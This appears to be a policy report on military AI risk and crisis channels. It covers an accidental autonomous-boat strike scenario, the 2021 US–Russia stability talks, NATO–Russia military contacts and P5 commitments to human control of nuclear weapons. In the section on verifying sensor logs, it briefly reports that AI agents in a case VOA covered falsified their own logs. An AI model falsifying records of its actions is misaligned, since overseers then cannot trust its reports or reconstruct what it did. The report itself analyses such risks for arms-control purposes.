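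(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.18

An action that a real attacker would avoid is more persuasive. If an attacker would withdraw its boats only one time in five, and Washington would always withdraw them after an accident, seeing the boats leave lowers the suspected chance of an attack from 20 percent to about 5 percent. The percentages are made up, but they show why the row about what the Chinese crew will see is more persuasive than the row about orders.

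There is a precedent for a government disbelieving a rival's claim that a strike was a mistake. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said that intelligence officers had picked the wrong building while looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, and that their databases did not show the embassy's current location. It apologized, sent a senior diplomat to Beijing to go through the errors, and later paid compensation. The Chinese government rejected the explanation as unconvincing. A fault in a neural network would be much harder to explain than a database error.

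The Pentagon could offer the boat's sensor logs as evidence. It could send a cryptographic hash with its first message. This is a short string computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. China could recompute the hash when the logs arrived to check that nobody had edited them since. But the hash would not prove that the logs were accurate at 02:51. VOA reported that the agents in the Hugging Face case falsified logs themselves, so even the owner of a more capable system might not know whether to trust its records.

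Chinese officials could accept the explanation and still have reason to be angry. A person allowed the boat to fire without asking for approval, and the same software runs on other boats. If Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding correctly, the accident might also break a promise about human involvement in military decisions, at least in the broader of his two versions. American lawyers might therefore want to remove the line about the practice target, which is the only part of the message that explains how the accident could have happened.

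## The US–Russia strategic stability talks and why they ended

Washington and Moscow have nothing like the AI incident channel that Bessent described. The closest they are known to have come to official talks on military AI was the strategic stability dialogue their diplomats held in Geneva in 2021. One American participant told reporters that AI came up there. Washington broke off the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and no AI proposal from either side had become public by then.

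### How the dialogue worked

A strategic stability dialogue comes before arms control negotiations. Officials from each side explain what worries them about the other's forces and try to agree on which of these worries they could negotiate over, but they don't draft a treaty.

The talks began with a mandate from Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin, who promised a "deliberate and robust" dialogue in Geneva on June 16, 2021, to prepare the way for arms control and measures to reduce risk. Their *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (White House, 2021) named no weapon or technology for discussion, so their officials could raise almost anything, including AI.

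Senior diplomats then lead a plenary, a full meeting that includes officials from other agencies. Wendy Sherman, the deputy secretary of state, headed the American team in 2021. *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports that her team included people from the National Security Council and the Defense and Energy departments. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, headed the Russian team. According to the state news agency TASS, he said that Russia's nuclear and space corporations, Rosatom and Roscosmos, also took part. Each side sent the other written questions before the September meeting, and the delegations answered them there.

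A plenary is too short and formal for technical disputes. In July the Russians complained about American missile defenses, the Americans gave their usual answer that these were meant for Iran and North Korea, and the conversation moved on. Expert groups exist to break such disputes into specific questions. Officers and engineers can ask how many interceptors the other side plans to build and which missiles these could hit, and their answers give delegates something narrower to argue about at the next plenary.

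### The rounds before 2021

In April 2017, Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told Secretary of State Rex Tillerson that he wanted to resume a "pragmatic" dialogue (Tennis, *Russia Suggests Revived Arms Talks*, 2017). The first Trump administration held its first round of talks that September and its last in 2020. Reif and Bugos date the last round to August, while *U.S. and Russia Re-launch Strategic Stability Dialogue* (2021), from the Polish research institute PISM, dates it to October.

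In 2020 the two countries set up three working groups, on warheads and doctrine, on verification, and on space systems. None had AI in its title. The urgent question was New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was due to expire in February 2021.

The two governments came fairly close to a deal to extend New START for a year and freeze their total numbers of warheads for the same period. The Trump administration also wanted detailed definitions and verification, and Russia then dismissed the proposal. Ryabkov later called it "a one-time offer", according to Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*. Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years a few days before it expired. The failed freeze is a discouraging precedent for AI, because the two sides could not agree on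 how to define and verify even warheads, which are physical objects that inspectors can count.

### July 2021: what is known about AI

Sherman and Ryabkov met in Geneva on July 28. What is public about AI at that meeting appears to come from a single briefing, which a senior State Department official gave reporters on condition of anonymity. The reporters understood it somewhat differently:

- Reif and Bugos write that the two sides "touched on" space, cyberspace policy and the strategic implications of AI.
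- AP's *US, Russia hold ‘professional’ arms talks despite tensions* reports that the agenda "delved into" space, AI and cyber matters, and that the cyber discussion was about nuclear weapons and strategy, not ransomware or hacking.
- *U.S., Russia hold nuclear talks in Geneva after summit push*, a wire report, quotes the official only on "new emerging technologies". It then gives AI-controlled weapons as an example, but that appears to be the reporter's own.

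None of these accounts quotes either delegation on AI or identifies who raised the subject. The Russian Foreign Ministry's short statement covered strategic stability, arms control and risk reduction in general terms. It is reasonable to accept that AI came up, since the official had little reason to invent it, but "touched on" is probably the better description. The delegations had one day, and Andrey Baklitskiy, a Russian researcher in Geneva, described the meeting as "just meet and greet".

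Two weeks later the defense ministers, Lloyd Austin and Sergei Shoigu, spoke by telephone about transparency and reducing risks. The Pentagon's short account, as Reif and Bugos quote it, gives no details.

### The two working groups

The plenary met again on September 30. The U.S. Department of State's *Joint Statement on the Outcomes of the U.S* (2021) announced a Working Group on Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control and a Working Group on Capabilities and Actions with Strategic Effects. The two-paragraph statement lists no topics for either group. A senior American official called the discussion "detailed and dynamic" but, as The Independent noted, gave no specifics.

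Ryabkov gave the best public explanation of how the two working groups would divide their work. In TASS's *Russia, US agree to set up two working groups on strategic stability*, he said the arms control group would deal with "concepts and theories", while the group on capabilities and actions would deal with the technical side of the two arsenals and "each other's actions" that might have a strategic effect.

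Arms control usually deals with things a country owns, such as missiles. The word "actions" also covered things a country does, such as flying a bomber near a border or intruding into a command network, which can cause alarm even if no new weapon is involved. The group could therefore have discussed cyberattacks without having to define a cyber weapon.

AI would have fitted the group's title less neatly. An autonomous submarine with a nuclear warhead is clearly a capability. Software that sorts radar signals for a warning center is also one in a sense, but its owner could call it an internal matter that affects no one else. To bring such software into the talks, the Americans or the Russians would have had to argue that a false alarm in Moscow endangers Washington. That argument is easy to make, and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents already rests on it, but neither side is known to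 have made it about AI in this group.

Analysts tried to guess the agenda, and later writing sometimes treats their guesses as the agenda itself. The table separates the two.

| Subject | What officials disclosed | What outsiders expected or suggested |
|---|---|---|
| AI | An unnamed American said it came up in July | The Congressional Research Service suggested "emerging technologies" in general |
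| Autonomous weapons | Nothing known | AI-controlled weapons, an example in a wire report |
| Cyber operations | The same American said the July talks covered them where they affected nuclear weapons; Ryabkov wanted them included | Attacks on nuclear command |
| Hypersonic weapons | Washington wanted limits on new kinds of intercontinental delivery systems | Named by Bugos and by Rose Gottemoeller |
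| Missile defense | Russia raised it in July | Named by Gottemoeller |
| Long-range conventional weapons | Russia wanted them included | Named by Bugos |
| Tactical nuclear weapons | Washington wanted them included | Named by Bugos |

Gottemoeller, who had been the chief American negotiator of New START, was speaking before the groups had names. Bugos wrote specifically about the group on capabilities and actions, and did not include AI among its likely topics. The Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises Congress, wrote only that the wider agenda "could" include emerging technologies.

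Negotiators could start from an existing treaty, New START, for some hypersonic weapons, but they had no such rules for AI. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that the treaty might apply to Avangard, a Russian glide vehicle that maneuvers at hypersonic speed toward its target.

### What each side wanted

Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in early September that the United States wanted to keep New START's limits, restrict new kinds of intercontinental delivery systems, and cover all nuclear warheads. The warhead goal was aimed mainly at Russia's shorter-range tactical weapons, which New START left out. The American delegation also complained in July that China was expanding its arsenal and refusing to discuss it.

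Moscow wanted what Ryabkov called a new "security equation" covering every weapon that affects strategic stability, nuclear or conventional, offensive or defensive. Russian officials asked for "a joint review of each other's security concerns" before discussing limits.

Some simple arithmetic shows why Russia put these weapons together. Suppose that it has 1,550 deployed warheads and an American first strike destroys 90 percent of them:

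1,550 × 0.10 = 155 warheads left

The United States had 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles at the time. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11, or about 7 percent of those left, which would hardly change the outcome. Now suppose that accurate conventional missiles raise the share destroyed to 98 percent:

1,550 × 0.02 = 31 warheads left

The same interceptors could now engage more than a third of them. These percentages are invented, and no American government could count on destroying 98 percent of its targets. But the example shows why Russian planners worry about a defense that looks small, and why they would not discuss nuclear missiles without also discussing missile defense.

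AI could affect this calculation because much of Russia's force is on trucks and submarines that survive by being hard to find. Software that picks out missile trucks in satellite images would raise the share an attack would destroy, just as better missiles would. Russia therefore had its own reason to put AI in the equation, although the published versions don't include it.

The talks did cover cyber operations. *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability* (Romashkina, 2022), a paper by a Russian specialist in information security, describes space and cybersecurity as subjects of "paramount importance" in the Russian position. Officials of the two countries' security councils had held five consultations on cybersecurity, counting smaller ones. The Americans mainly wanted Russia to stop criminal gangs that attacked American companies with ransomware, while the Russians wanted to talk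 about attacks on military command systems.

Romashkina suggested that the two countries work toward a political pledge not to launch cyberattacks on each other's strategic control systems. Colin Kahl later proposed a similar pledge for the United States and China, limited to AI. The University of Turku's *U.S.-Russia Strategic Stability Dialogue* also identified threats to nuclear command as the main overlap between the cyber consultations and the stability talks. AI could have come up in this context, since an attack that feeds false data to a warning system does more damage if software interprets the data and nobody checks it.

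The public evidence suggests that AI was a low priority for both governments. Neither the goals Jenkins announced nor the accounts of Russia's equation included it, and the July official mentioned it alongside space and cyber. The Americans may also have lacked an agreed position. Ryabkov said in Geneva on October 1 that American ideas were still "immature" because the Biden administration had not finished its Nuclear Posture Review. The review's commitment to human involvement in nuclear decisions came a year later, so in autumn 2021 Sherman's team could not yet ask Moscow to match it.

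### January 2022 and the end of the talks

The delegations had agreed that the working groups would meet before a third plenary. Ryabkov said on Russian television in early December that he expected several such meetings, according to TASS's *Russia, US should agree on drafting substitute for New START*. Neither group is known to have produced anything.

By then Russia was massing troops near Ukraine. On December 17 it published two draft treaties that would have barred NATO from admitting new members and from military activity in Ukraine. Sherman and Ryabkov met again in Geneva on January 10, 2022, in what the Americans called an extraordinary session of the dialogue. This time each brought a senior officer: Lieutenant General James Mingus, director of operations for the US Joint Staff, and Colonel General Alexander Fomin, a Russian deputy defense minister.

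The subject of the talks had changed, so the presence of the two generals doesn't show that the dialogue was becoming more practical. Sherman offered to discuss limits on missiles in Europe and on the size of exercises, but refused to discuss closing NATO to new members, the issue Ryabkov insisted on. Public accounts of the day concern Ukraine and European security and don't mention AI.

In June 2021, Biden told reporters that it would be clear within "six months to a year" whether the dialogue mattered. Washington suspended it a little over eight months later, after Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022.

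Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the immediate cause, but the dialogue was easy to end because it rested on a promise by two presidents rather than a treaty and had produced no results. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy kept its yearly review with the Soviets partly because it had complaints to raise. In 2022 American diplomats had nothing comparable to gain in Geneva, and meeting Ryabkov while Russian forces advanced on Kyiv would have made relations look normal.

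There was a case for continuing the dialogue anyway, because Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert three days after the invasion, and a forum on misread signals is most useful at such a time. But the dialogue worked through prepared questions and meetings months apart. It was not designed for emergencies, and the two governments kept other links for urgent messages.

In November 2022 Ryabkov regretted that Washington had suspended "quite a few formats" but told an interviewer that Russia was "not standing here begging" for the talks to resume, according to TASS. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered nuclear arms control talks without preconditions. Russia refused, arguing that it could not separate arms control from American support for Ukraine.

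### The expiry of New START

New START remained in force for four years after the dialogue ended, but it stopped working long before it expired. The two countries had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The treaty's joint commission was due to meet in Cairo in late November 2022, but Russia called off the meeting the day before. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, while promising to respect its numerical limits.

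In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to those limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Trump called this "a good idea". But Ryabkov told Izvestia in October that the two sides were not considering a revival of the joint commission, according to PIR Center's *From the NPT to Outer Space* (2025), a Russian publication. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

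Perry World House attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American concern that the US arsenal might be too small now that China was expanding its own. Trump wanted "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that included China, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. China has over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000.

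New START had no rules on AI, but its expiry may increase AI's role. While both sides carried out the treaty, each regularly received data on the other's missiles and bombers and could make up to 18 inspections a year. Without these, analysts have to estimate more from satellite images and intercepted signals, and armed forces increasingly use software for this work. Wrong counts are also harder to correct without inspections. The two countries still have their 1988 agreement on launch notices, which is separate from New START.

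### Has AI come up since?

Washington and Moscow agreed to restore high-level military dialogue in 2026, in the same week that New START expired. The US military said the dialogue was meant to avoid miscalculation, and the published accounts don't mention AI.

The stability talks remained suspended, and on June 23 Ryabkov told a Moscow forum that no such dialogue existed. According to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he said the United States had signaled that some questions could be discussed, possibly between the two countries alone, but that a full dialogue would require a change in American policy toward Russia. By October, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was saying that the talks should resume urgently because they would take a long time, according to 24 Chasa. He claimed that the world lacked a legal framework for strategic nuclear stability for the first time in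 history, but it had also lacked one before 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic arms.

Trump preferred three-way talks. In September he urged Xi to join arms control negotiations with the United States and Russia, according to a White House statement in Sputnik's *Trump Advocates Arms Control Talks With China and Russia* (2026).

Russian officials have usually discussed military AI elsewhere. In a statement to the United Nations, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) expressed interest in a substantive discussion and pointed to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which doesn't cover warning software. Ryabkov has also played down the danger. Asked at a Moscow conference whether Russia could ensure nuclear security amid competition in AI, he said that the country's work on nuclear deterrence would protect it for decades,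 according to WDEZ, an American radio station. Deterrence may protect Russia from a deliberate attack, but it doesn't protect against a false alarm in Russia's own warning system.

There is one report of official discussions on exactly this subject. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), the South China Morning Post reported on November 11, 2026, that Russia was discussing with China and the United States a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. If this is right, Washington and Moscow took up AI in their nuclear forces again more than five years after the July 2021 meeting, with China involved.

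Eight days later, the three presidents promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI. They may have left the subject to that dialogue, or their officials may have failed to agree on a text in time. A commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals could cover missile warning and targeting, which Biden and Xi left out at Lima. It could also just add Russia to the Lima sentence, which would have been much easier to finish in eight days.

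## NATO–Russia military contacts, their collapse and what survived

From 2002 to 2014, Russian and NATO officers normally met every month through the NATO–Russia Council, far more often than American and Russian diplomats met for the stability talks. The council also ran a joint system for tracking aircraft. By the time diplomats commonly discussed military AI, little was left except occasional meetings and a few telephone lines. No NATO–Russia meeting is publicly known to have had AI on its agenda.

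### How the council worked

NATO and Russian leaders created the NATO-Russia Council in Rome on May 28, 2002. It replaced a 1997 body in which the allies had dealt with Russia as a bloc. In the new council, Russia was one of 20 equal members, each speaking for itself. Under the founding declaration, the council worked by consensus, so any member could block a decision.

The declaration also called for ambassadors and military representatives (the senior officers each country posts to NATO headquarters) to meet at least once a month, and for foreign ministers, defense ministers and chiefs of staff to meet twice a year. A preparatory committee met twice a month. The council eventually had more than 25 working groups and committees, according to *NATO-Russia Council in Details* (2017), a text from Russian state media.

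Leaders chose the subjects and left the drafting to experts. In Rome, for example, the leaders asked for a general concept for joint peacekeeping operations. That September, NATO (2002) reported that a working group had been meeting regularly to develop it. On defense against shorter-range missiles, the declaration told officials to consult on concepts and terminology, analyze whether the two sides' systems could work together, and explore joint exercises.

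NATO also opened a military liaison mission in Moscow in 2002. Its head, the British major general Peter Williams, told RFE/RL (2002) that the Rome summit had begun a new era of cooperation. The Russian military analyst Pavel Felgenhauer wondered whether the council would produce only "useless talking".

### A shared picture of the sky

The Cooperative Airspace Initiative is good evidence that the council did practical work as well as holding discussions. It was meant to help NATO and Russia respond when terrorists might have seized an airliner near the border between their airspaces. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, air forces were likely to send fighters to intercept a plane whose pilot stopped answering the radio, and near the border two rival air forces might intercept the same plane.

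The system linked three pairs of air traffic control centers:

- Bodø in Norway with Murmansk;
- Warsaw with Kaliningrad;
- Ankara in Turkey with Rostov-on-Don.

These centers sent radar tracks, which show an aircraft's current and past positions, to two coordination centers in Warsaw and Moscow. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, the software combined civilian and military sensor data into one picture, and direct telephone lines connected the coordination centers.

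If an aircraft behaved strangely, controllers at the local centers would identify it together, raise the alert and agree how to keep other traffic safe. Warsaw and Moscow monitored the wider region and coordinated the response. Yuriy Tokarev described this arrangement in a speech published by the UN's civil aviation agency, and said each site could block the transmission of any information it considered confidential. The two sides could therefore share live data without opening their whole air defense networks to each other.

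The system took years to build. The first data connection between its two halves came on December 12, 2007, and engineers then began testing the exchange of radar tracks (NATO, 2008). In June 2011, Polish and Turkish F-16s and Russian Su-27s used the system in two days of flights to practice handling a hijacked airliner, according to *Vigilance in the Skies* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In November 2012, the two sides tested it again with a computer simulation that covered all three border areas and was directed from Warsaw and Moscow (NATO, 2012).

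The initiative did little about the most common danger, military aircraft flying too close to each other. *Cooperative Airspace Security*, a paper from the University of Maryland, recommended extending it to data on military aircraft. That would have been much harder to accept than sharing data on civilian flights, because an air force may not want a rival to know where its bombers are.

In April 2014, NATO suspended all practical cooperation with Russia, including this project, over Russia's military intervention in Ukraine. Public accounts don't show when the data links stopped operating. In June 2016, *Cleared for Takeoff* (Frear 2016) described the initiative as something the council had "previously operated" and called for its return. There is no public sign that it restarted.

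### From suspension to closed missions

Political crises had interrupted the contacts before. Russia suspended its participation in the council's predecessor in 1999 over NATO's bombing of Serbia (Lunn, 2013, *The NATO-Russia Council*). NATO halted formal council meetings for several months after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. Both times the contacts resumed fairly soon.

In 2014 NATO tried to end its cooperation with Russia but keep talking. It left channels open at the level of ambassadors and above, according to the background text *NATO Russia Council*, but the council did not meet again for almost two years, until April 2016. That meeting dealt partly with transparency, risk reduction and communication between the armed forces. Frear complained that it did not take up the airspace initiative.

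The top commanders also began to talk again. General Petr Pavel, the Czech chairman of NATO's Military Committee, telephoned Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, in March 2017. NATO's supreme commander in Europe, the American general Curtis Scaparrotti, met Gerasimov in Baku in April 2018, and his successor, Tod Wolters, did so in February 2020. The short public statements on these contacts mention exercises and the prevention of incidents, but not AI. NATO's generals could discuss such matters with the man who controlled Russia's forces. The American defense secretary can't do the same by calling China's defense minister, who doesn't control China's forces.

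In October 2021 NATO expelled eight members of Russia's mission in Brussels, calling them undeclared intelligence officers. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov responded on October 18 by suspending the work of the whole mission and closing NATO's liaison mission and information office in Moscow. NATO countries that wanted to reach Russia could contact its ambassador to Belgium, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026). The NATO–Russia Council last met on January 12, 2022, two days after American and Russian diplomats discussed Ukraine in Geneva and six weeks before Russia invaded.

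### Why AI never reached the council

The 2002 declaration doesn't mention AI or autonomous systems, though it does promise more scientific cooperation. Members could add subjects by mutual agreement, but nobody is publicly known to have proposed AI. After the final meeting in January 2022, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the allies had offered to discuss exercises, dangerous incidents, arms control, and threats in space and cyberspace, but he did not list AI separately.

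NATO's defense ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy on October 21, 2021, three days after Lavrov announced the closures. One of its principles is that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in an unintended way. Russian and NATO officers could usefully have compared how they planned to do that, but the working groups where they might have done so had stopped seven years earlier.

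The dates are only part of the explanation. Formal UN expert talks on autonomous weapons began in 2017, with Russia and most NATO members taking part, and the council met several times between then and July 2019. Its ambassadors could have raised the subject without waiting for a NATO strategy. But they had few meetings, and the war in eastern Ukraine and the collapse of a treaty on medium-range missiles were more pressing. Without working groups, they could also have done little with AI beyond exchanging statements.

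### The lines for Syria and Ukraine

The United States and Russia set up their own narrower links where their forces might collide. On October 20, 2015, three weeks after Russia began bombing in Syria, the two defense ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety there. It gave crews radio frequencies and established a telephone line between the American air operations center in Qatar and the Russian air base at Hmeimim in Syria. The governments did not publish the text, so outsiders can't check what it required of drones.

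American and Russian officers used the line often. On September 17, 2016, aircraft of the American-led coalition bombed Syrian soldiers near the city of Deir ez-Zor, mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. Russian officers called, but their usual American contact was away from the phone and they chose to wait for him. An American investigation found that this delayed the message by 27 minutes, during which the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes. The bombing stopped once the message got through.

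In February 2018 several hundred fighters, including Russian mercenaries, advanced on a position that held American special forces and their Syrian allies. American officers used the line to ask the Russians about them. According to Defense Secretary James Mattis, the Russian command said the fighters were not its people. The Americans then attacked from the air and killed many of the fighters. The call didn't prevent the clash, but it established that the two armed forces were not officially fighting each other.

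In March 2022, the Pentagon announced a new line for the war in Ukraine between US European Command in Germany and the Russian Defense Ministry. American officers tested it every day. Reuters reported that by late November they had used it for a real message only once, to express concern about Russian operations near important infrastructure. The line may have been quiet because there were few emergencies, so its rare use doesn't show that it failed. Americans and Russians also had less to tell each other than in Syria, because they weren't flying in the same airspace over Ukraine.

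### What came back in 2026

Washington stopped regular high-level military contact shortly before the invasion but kept an emergency line, according to *US, Russia to re-establish military-to-military talks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. On February 5, 2026, Washington and Moscow agreed to restore the high-level dialogue, shortly after General Alexus Grynkewich met senior Russian and Ukrainian officers in Abu Dhabi.

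Grynkewich commands US forces in Europe and is also NATO's supreme commander there. The agreement is between Washington and Moscow, so it doesn't revive the council or bring the other allies into the talks. But it gives Gerasimov a recognized way to reach the officer who would lead NATO's forces in a war.

It is uncertain whether anyone has used it. In August, Martin O'Donnell, a spokesman for NATO's military headquarters, said that NATO considered its military channels with Russia open and that Grynkewich was ready to speak with Gerasimov. He would not say whether the two had spoken. O'Donnell's comments appeared in a Politico interview with Nikolai Korchunov, Russia's ambassador to Norway, and the Greek newspaper To Pontiki (2026) published a version of it. That same week, the director of the CIA flew to Moscow, reportedly to warn Russia against escalating with NATO's Baltic members, so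 Washington apparently preferred to deliver a message that serious in person.

In April 2024 Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko said that the West had brought all channels of dialogue to a "critical zero", according to SowetanLIVE's *Russia says dialogue with Nato at zero* (2024). In October 2026 he told a Russian state news agency that Russia and NATO had an emergency channel and that "when necessary, we use it" (RT, 2026). The two remarks don't necessarily conflict, because an emergency line can work even when there is no dialogue. Grushko didn't say who answers calls on the channel or when it was last used.

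Both sides say they want such links. Grynkewich told the Italian newspaper La Stampa in November that channels with Russia help prevent misunderstandings, according to Vesti (2026). Grushko has argued for more than a telephone link, saying in TASS's *Russia urges NATO to restore military dialogue* that the two sides could not solve their problems unless their military experts talked again.

### Can a telephone line cope with autonomous systems?

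Korchunov, Russia's deputy ambassador to NATO from 2009 to 2015, is one of the few officials to connect AI with NATO-Russia military contacts. He told Politico that autonomous systems and AI could leave commanders less time to decide, perhaps too little even for a phone call. He still wanted more direct contact between Grynkewich and Gerasimov, and meetings of senior officers from the Arctic countries. Russia benefits if NATO's restrictions on contact look dangerous, but his point about time should be taken seriously.

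He is right about some systems. A ship's automated gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile, and no duty officer can find a counterpart that fast. A long-range attack drone of the type Russia uses against Ukraine is much slower. At about 185 kilometers an hour, it would travel

185 × 27 / 60 ≈ 83 km

during a delay as long as the one in Syria in 2016. That is a long way near a border, but a competent duty officer needs only a few minutes to pass on a warning.

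Such a warning helped Poland on the night of September 9, 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered the country and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Belarusian officers had told the Polish military that drones were coming, and said that electronic jamming had thrown them off course. This helped the Poles know where to look, and Poland's top general, Wiesław Kukuła, acknowledged that the warning was useful. But it could not establish why the drones were there, and the Polish government still concluded that Russia had sent them deliberately.

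Officers can also use a line to establish who is responsible for an aircraft. If a drone approaches an American base, the duty officer can ask whether it is Russian. A Russian officer who says yes accepts responsibility for what the drone does. After a denial, the Russians have little ground for complaint if the Americans shoot it down, much as in 2018. This works whether a person or software is flying the drone, but not if the Russian officer doesn't know whose it is. That becomes more likely as armed forces use more drones that choose their own routes.

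A call also cannot recover a drone that no longer responds to its operators. At best, the owner can tell the other side what the drone is likely to do next, and the two sides would have to agree beforehand to share that information, as they would for an uncrewed boat at sea.

The airspace initiative would have suited this problem better than the telephone lines that survived it, because it sent tracks from one side to the other continuously, without anyone having to notice a problem and call. A successor could carry the tracks of uncrewed aircraft near a border and mark any that had lost contact with their operators. NATO and Russia would probably not agree to show each other drones on military missions, and under the old rules each site could withhold them. But they could start with stray drones, because an owner has less to lose by revealing where a drone is once it is heading for the wrong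 country.

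## Talks among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states

The war in Ukraine ended the US–Russia stability talks and the meetings of the NATO–Russia Council. But Russian diplomats still meet their American, British, French and Chinese counterparts in the P5 process. Each of the five governments has said in some form that humans must control nuclear weapons. As far as is publicly known, they have never said anything jointly about AI.

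### How the process works

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges the five to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, while its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty's members normally meet every five years to review it. In February 2008 Britain's defence secretary proposed a separate conference of the five, and they first met in London in September 2009. The official statements collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026) show that the five have since used these talks largely to prepare for the reviews, for example by agreeing on a common format for their national reports.

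One country at a time coordinates the process, convening the meetings, proposing topics and often reporting to other governments afterwards. Russia handed over to China in the second half of 2024, and Britain took over in September 2025. The five held ten formal conferences between 2009 and December 2021, and expert groups worked between them. Foreign ministry officials usually led the delegations. In Beijing in 2019, for example, Sergei Ryabkov, who later led Russia's team in the stability talks, met an American under secretary of state. The meetings that Russia and China chaired in 2024 were at working or expert level.

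The five decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Sahil Shah, in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), calls the process "a consultative forum, not a negotiating body". He writes that the Western members have largely refused business as usual with Russia since it invaded Ukraine, and that Britain has therefore been cautious about adding topics or sending higher-ranking officials.

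### The glossary and the doctrine talks

In 2011 the five states set up a working group, led by China, to write a glossary of nuclear terms. They published a first edition for the 2015 review conference and endorsed a second in December 2021. The two editions took ten years, even though the five had been discussing nuclear weapons with one another for decades. Terms such as "human control" would probably take longer, because the governments disagree about what the terms should require as well as how to translate them.

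In the doctrine talks, each country explains when it might use nuclear weapons and why it has the forces it does. The five states called these exchanges "a tangible risk reduction measure" in 2021. After a meeting in Dubai in December 2024, China said the discussion had been candid and would help avoid miscalculation.

Shah is less impressed by the exchanges, which he describes as formal presentations that have changed little and hardly test how one country interprets another's policy. He suggests that each delegation describe how it understands a rival's doctrine and forces, and that the rival then correct any mistakes. This method would suit discussions of AI well. A Russian delegate could describe what Moscow thinks American software does with satellite data before it reaches the president, and an American delegate could correct the most dangerous errors without revealing how the software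 works.

The five have also discussed how to reach each other in a crisis. In 2012 the United States showed the other delegations around its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the office that exchanges missile notices with Moscow. Shah writes that the American and Russian centers have never lost contact. But not all ten pairs of countries among the five have a comparable arrangement.

### The statement of January 2022

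On January 3, 2022, the leaders of the five countries declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had said the same in 1985, but the five had never said it together. A review conference had been due to open the next day, but the pandemic had forced another postponement.

The leaders also repeated that they did not target their nuclear weapons at each other or at any other state. This is only mildly reassuring, since crews can retarget a missile within minutes. In the sentence most relevant to AI, each country says it intends to maintain and strengthen its own measures against "unauthorized or unintended use". Safeguards on warning software would count as such measures, although the statement doesn't mention AI. As in the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, each government chooses its own safeguards and need not show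 them to anyone.

The New Agenda Coalition, a group of non-nuclear states that campaigns for disarmament, called the statement a necessary effort but pointed out that all five were modernizing their arsenals. It warned that reducing risks without disarming would feed "the illusion that we can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely".

Seven weeks after the statement, Russia invaded Ukraine, and three days later Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert. The statement did not stop him from using nuclear threats. It may have made those threats harder to defend, because other governments could quote his own words back to him, but it is hard to find a decision it changed. Even so, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the sentence in Shenzhen in November 2026.

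### What Washington, London and Paris promised in 2022

In a joint working paper submitted to the postponed review conference in August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised human "control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists this commitment alongside later statements by all five governments. A working paper states the policy of the governments that submit it, but it has no legal force and the conference does not vote on it.

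"Informing" extends the promise to the warnings and intelligence that reach a leader, and "executing" extends it to sending the order and releasing the weapon. Biden and Xi's later statement in Lima covers only the decision itself.

The 2022 wording is still open to interpretation. Each government decides for itself which actions are "critical", and it could argue that a program that only ranks satellite images for an analyst is not. "Involvement" could mean an officer who watches a screen and can do little else. In the hypothetical case of the president who wakes at 3:10 to a warning of attack, the duty general was involved but had no way to test what the software reported. Whether the government had broken its promise would depend on how strictly the commitment was read. Like the Lima sentence, the commitment leaves out conventional strikes and can't be verified.

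The State Department nevertheless called the commitment a "clear red line" in its *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* (2025). The commitment is fairly clear about a launch without any human decision, but much less clear about software that persuades a human to launch.

Each of the three governments has also stated the principle on its own. Britain had promised in June 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used. The US Nuclear Posture Review that October applied the joint wording to the president's decisions to start and stop using nuclear weapons. The Trump administration repeated the commitment in its national report for the 2026 review conference, and France referred to the 2022 paper in its own.

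### Asking Beijing and Moscow to match it

In February 2023, at the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague, the State Department proposed a declaration that applied the three-state nuclear wording to all states, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The version that other governments began joining that November omitted this wording, so joining it doesn't imply support for the nuclear commitment.

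In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, and that it would be especially welcome among the P5. Neither government is known to have adopted the three states' wording in reply.

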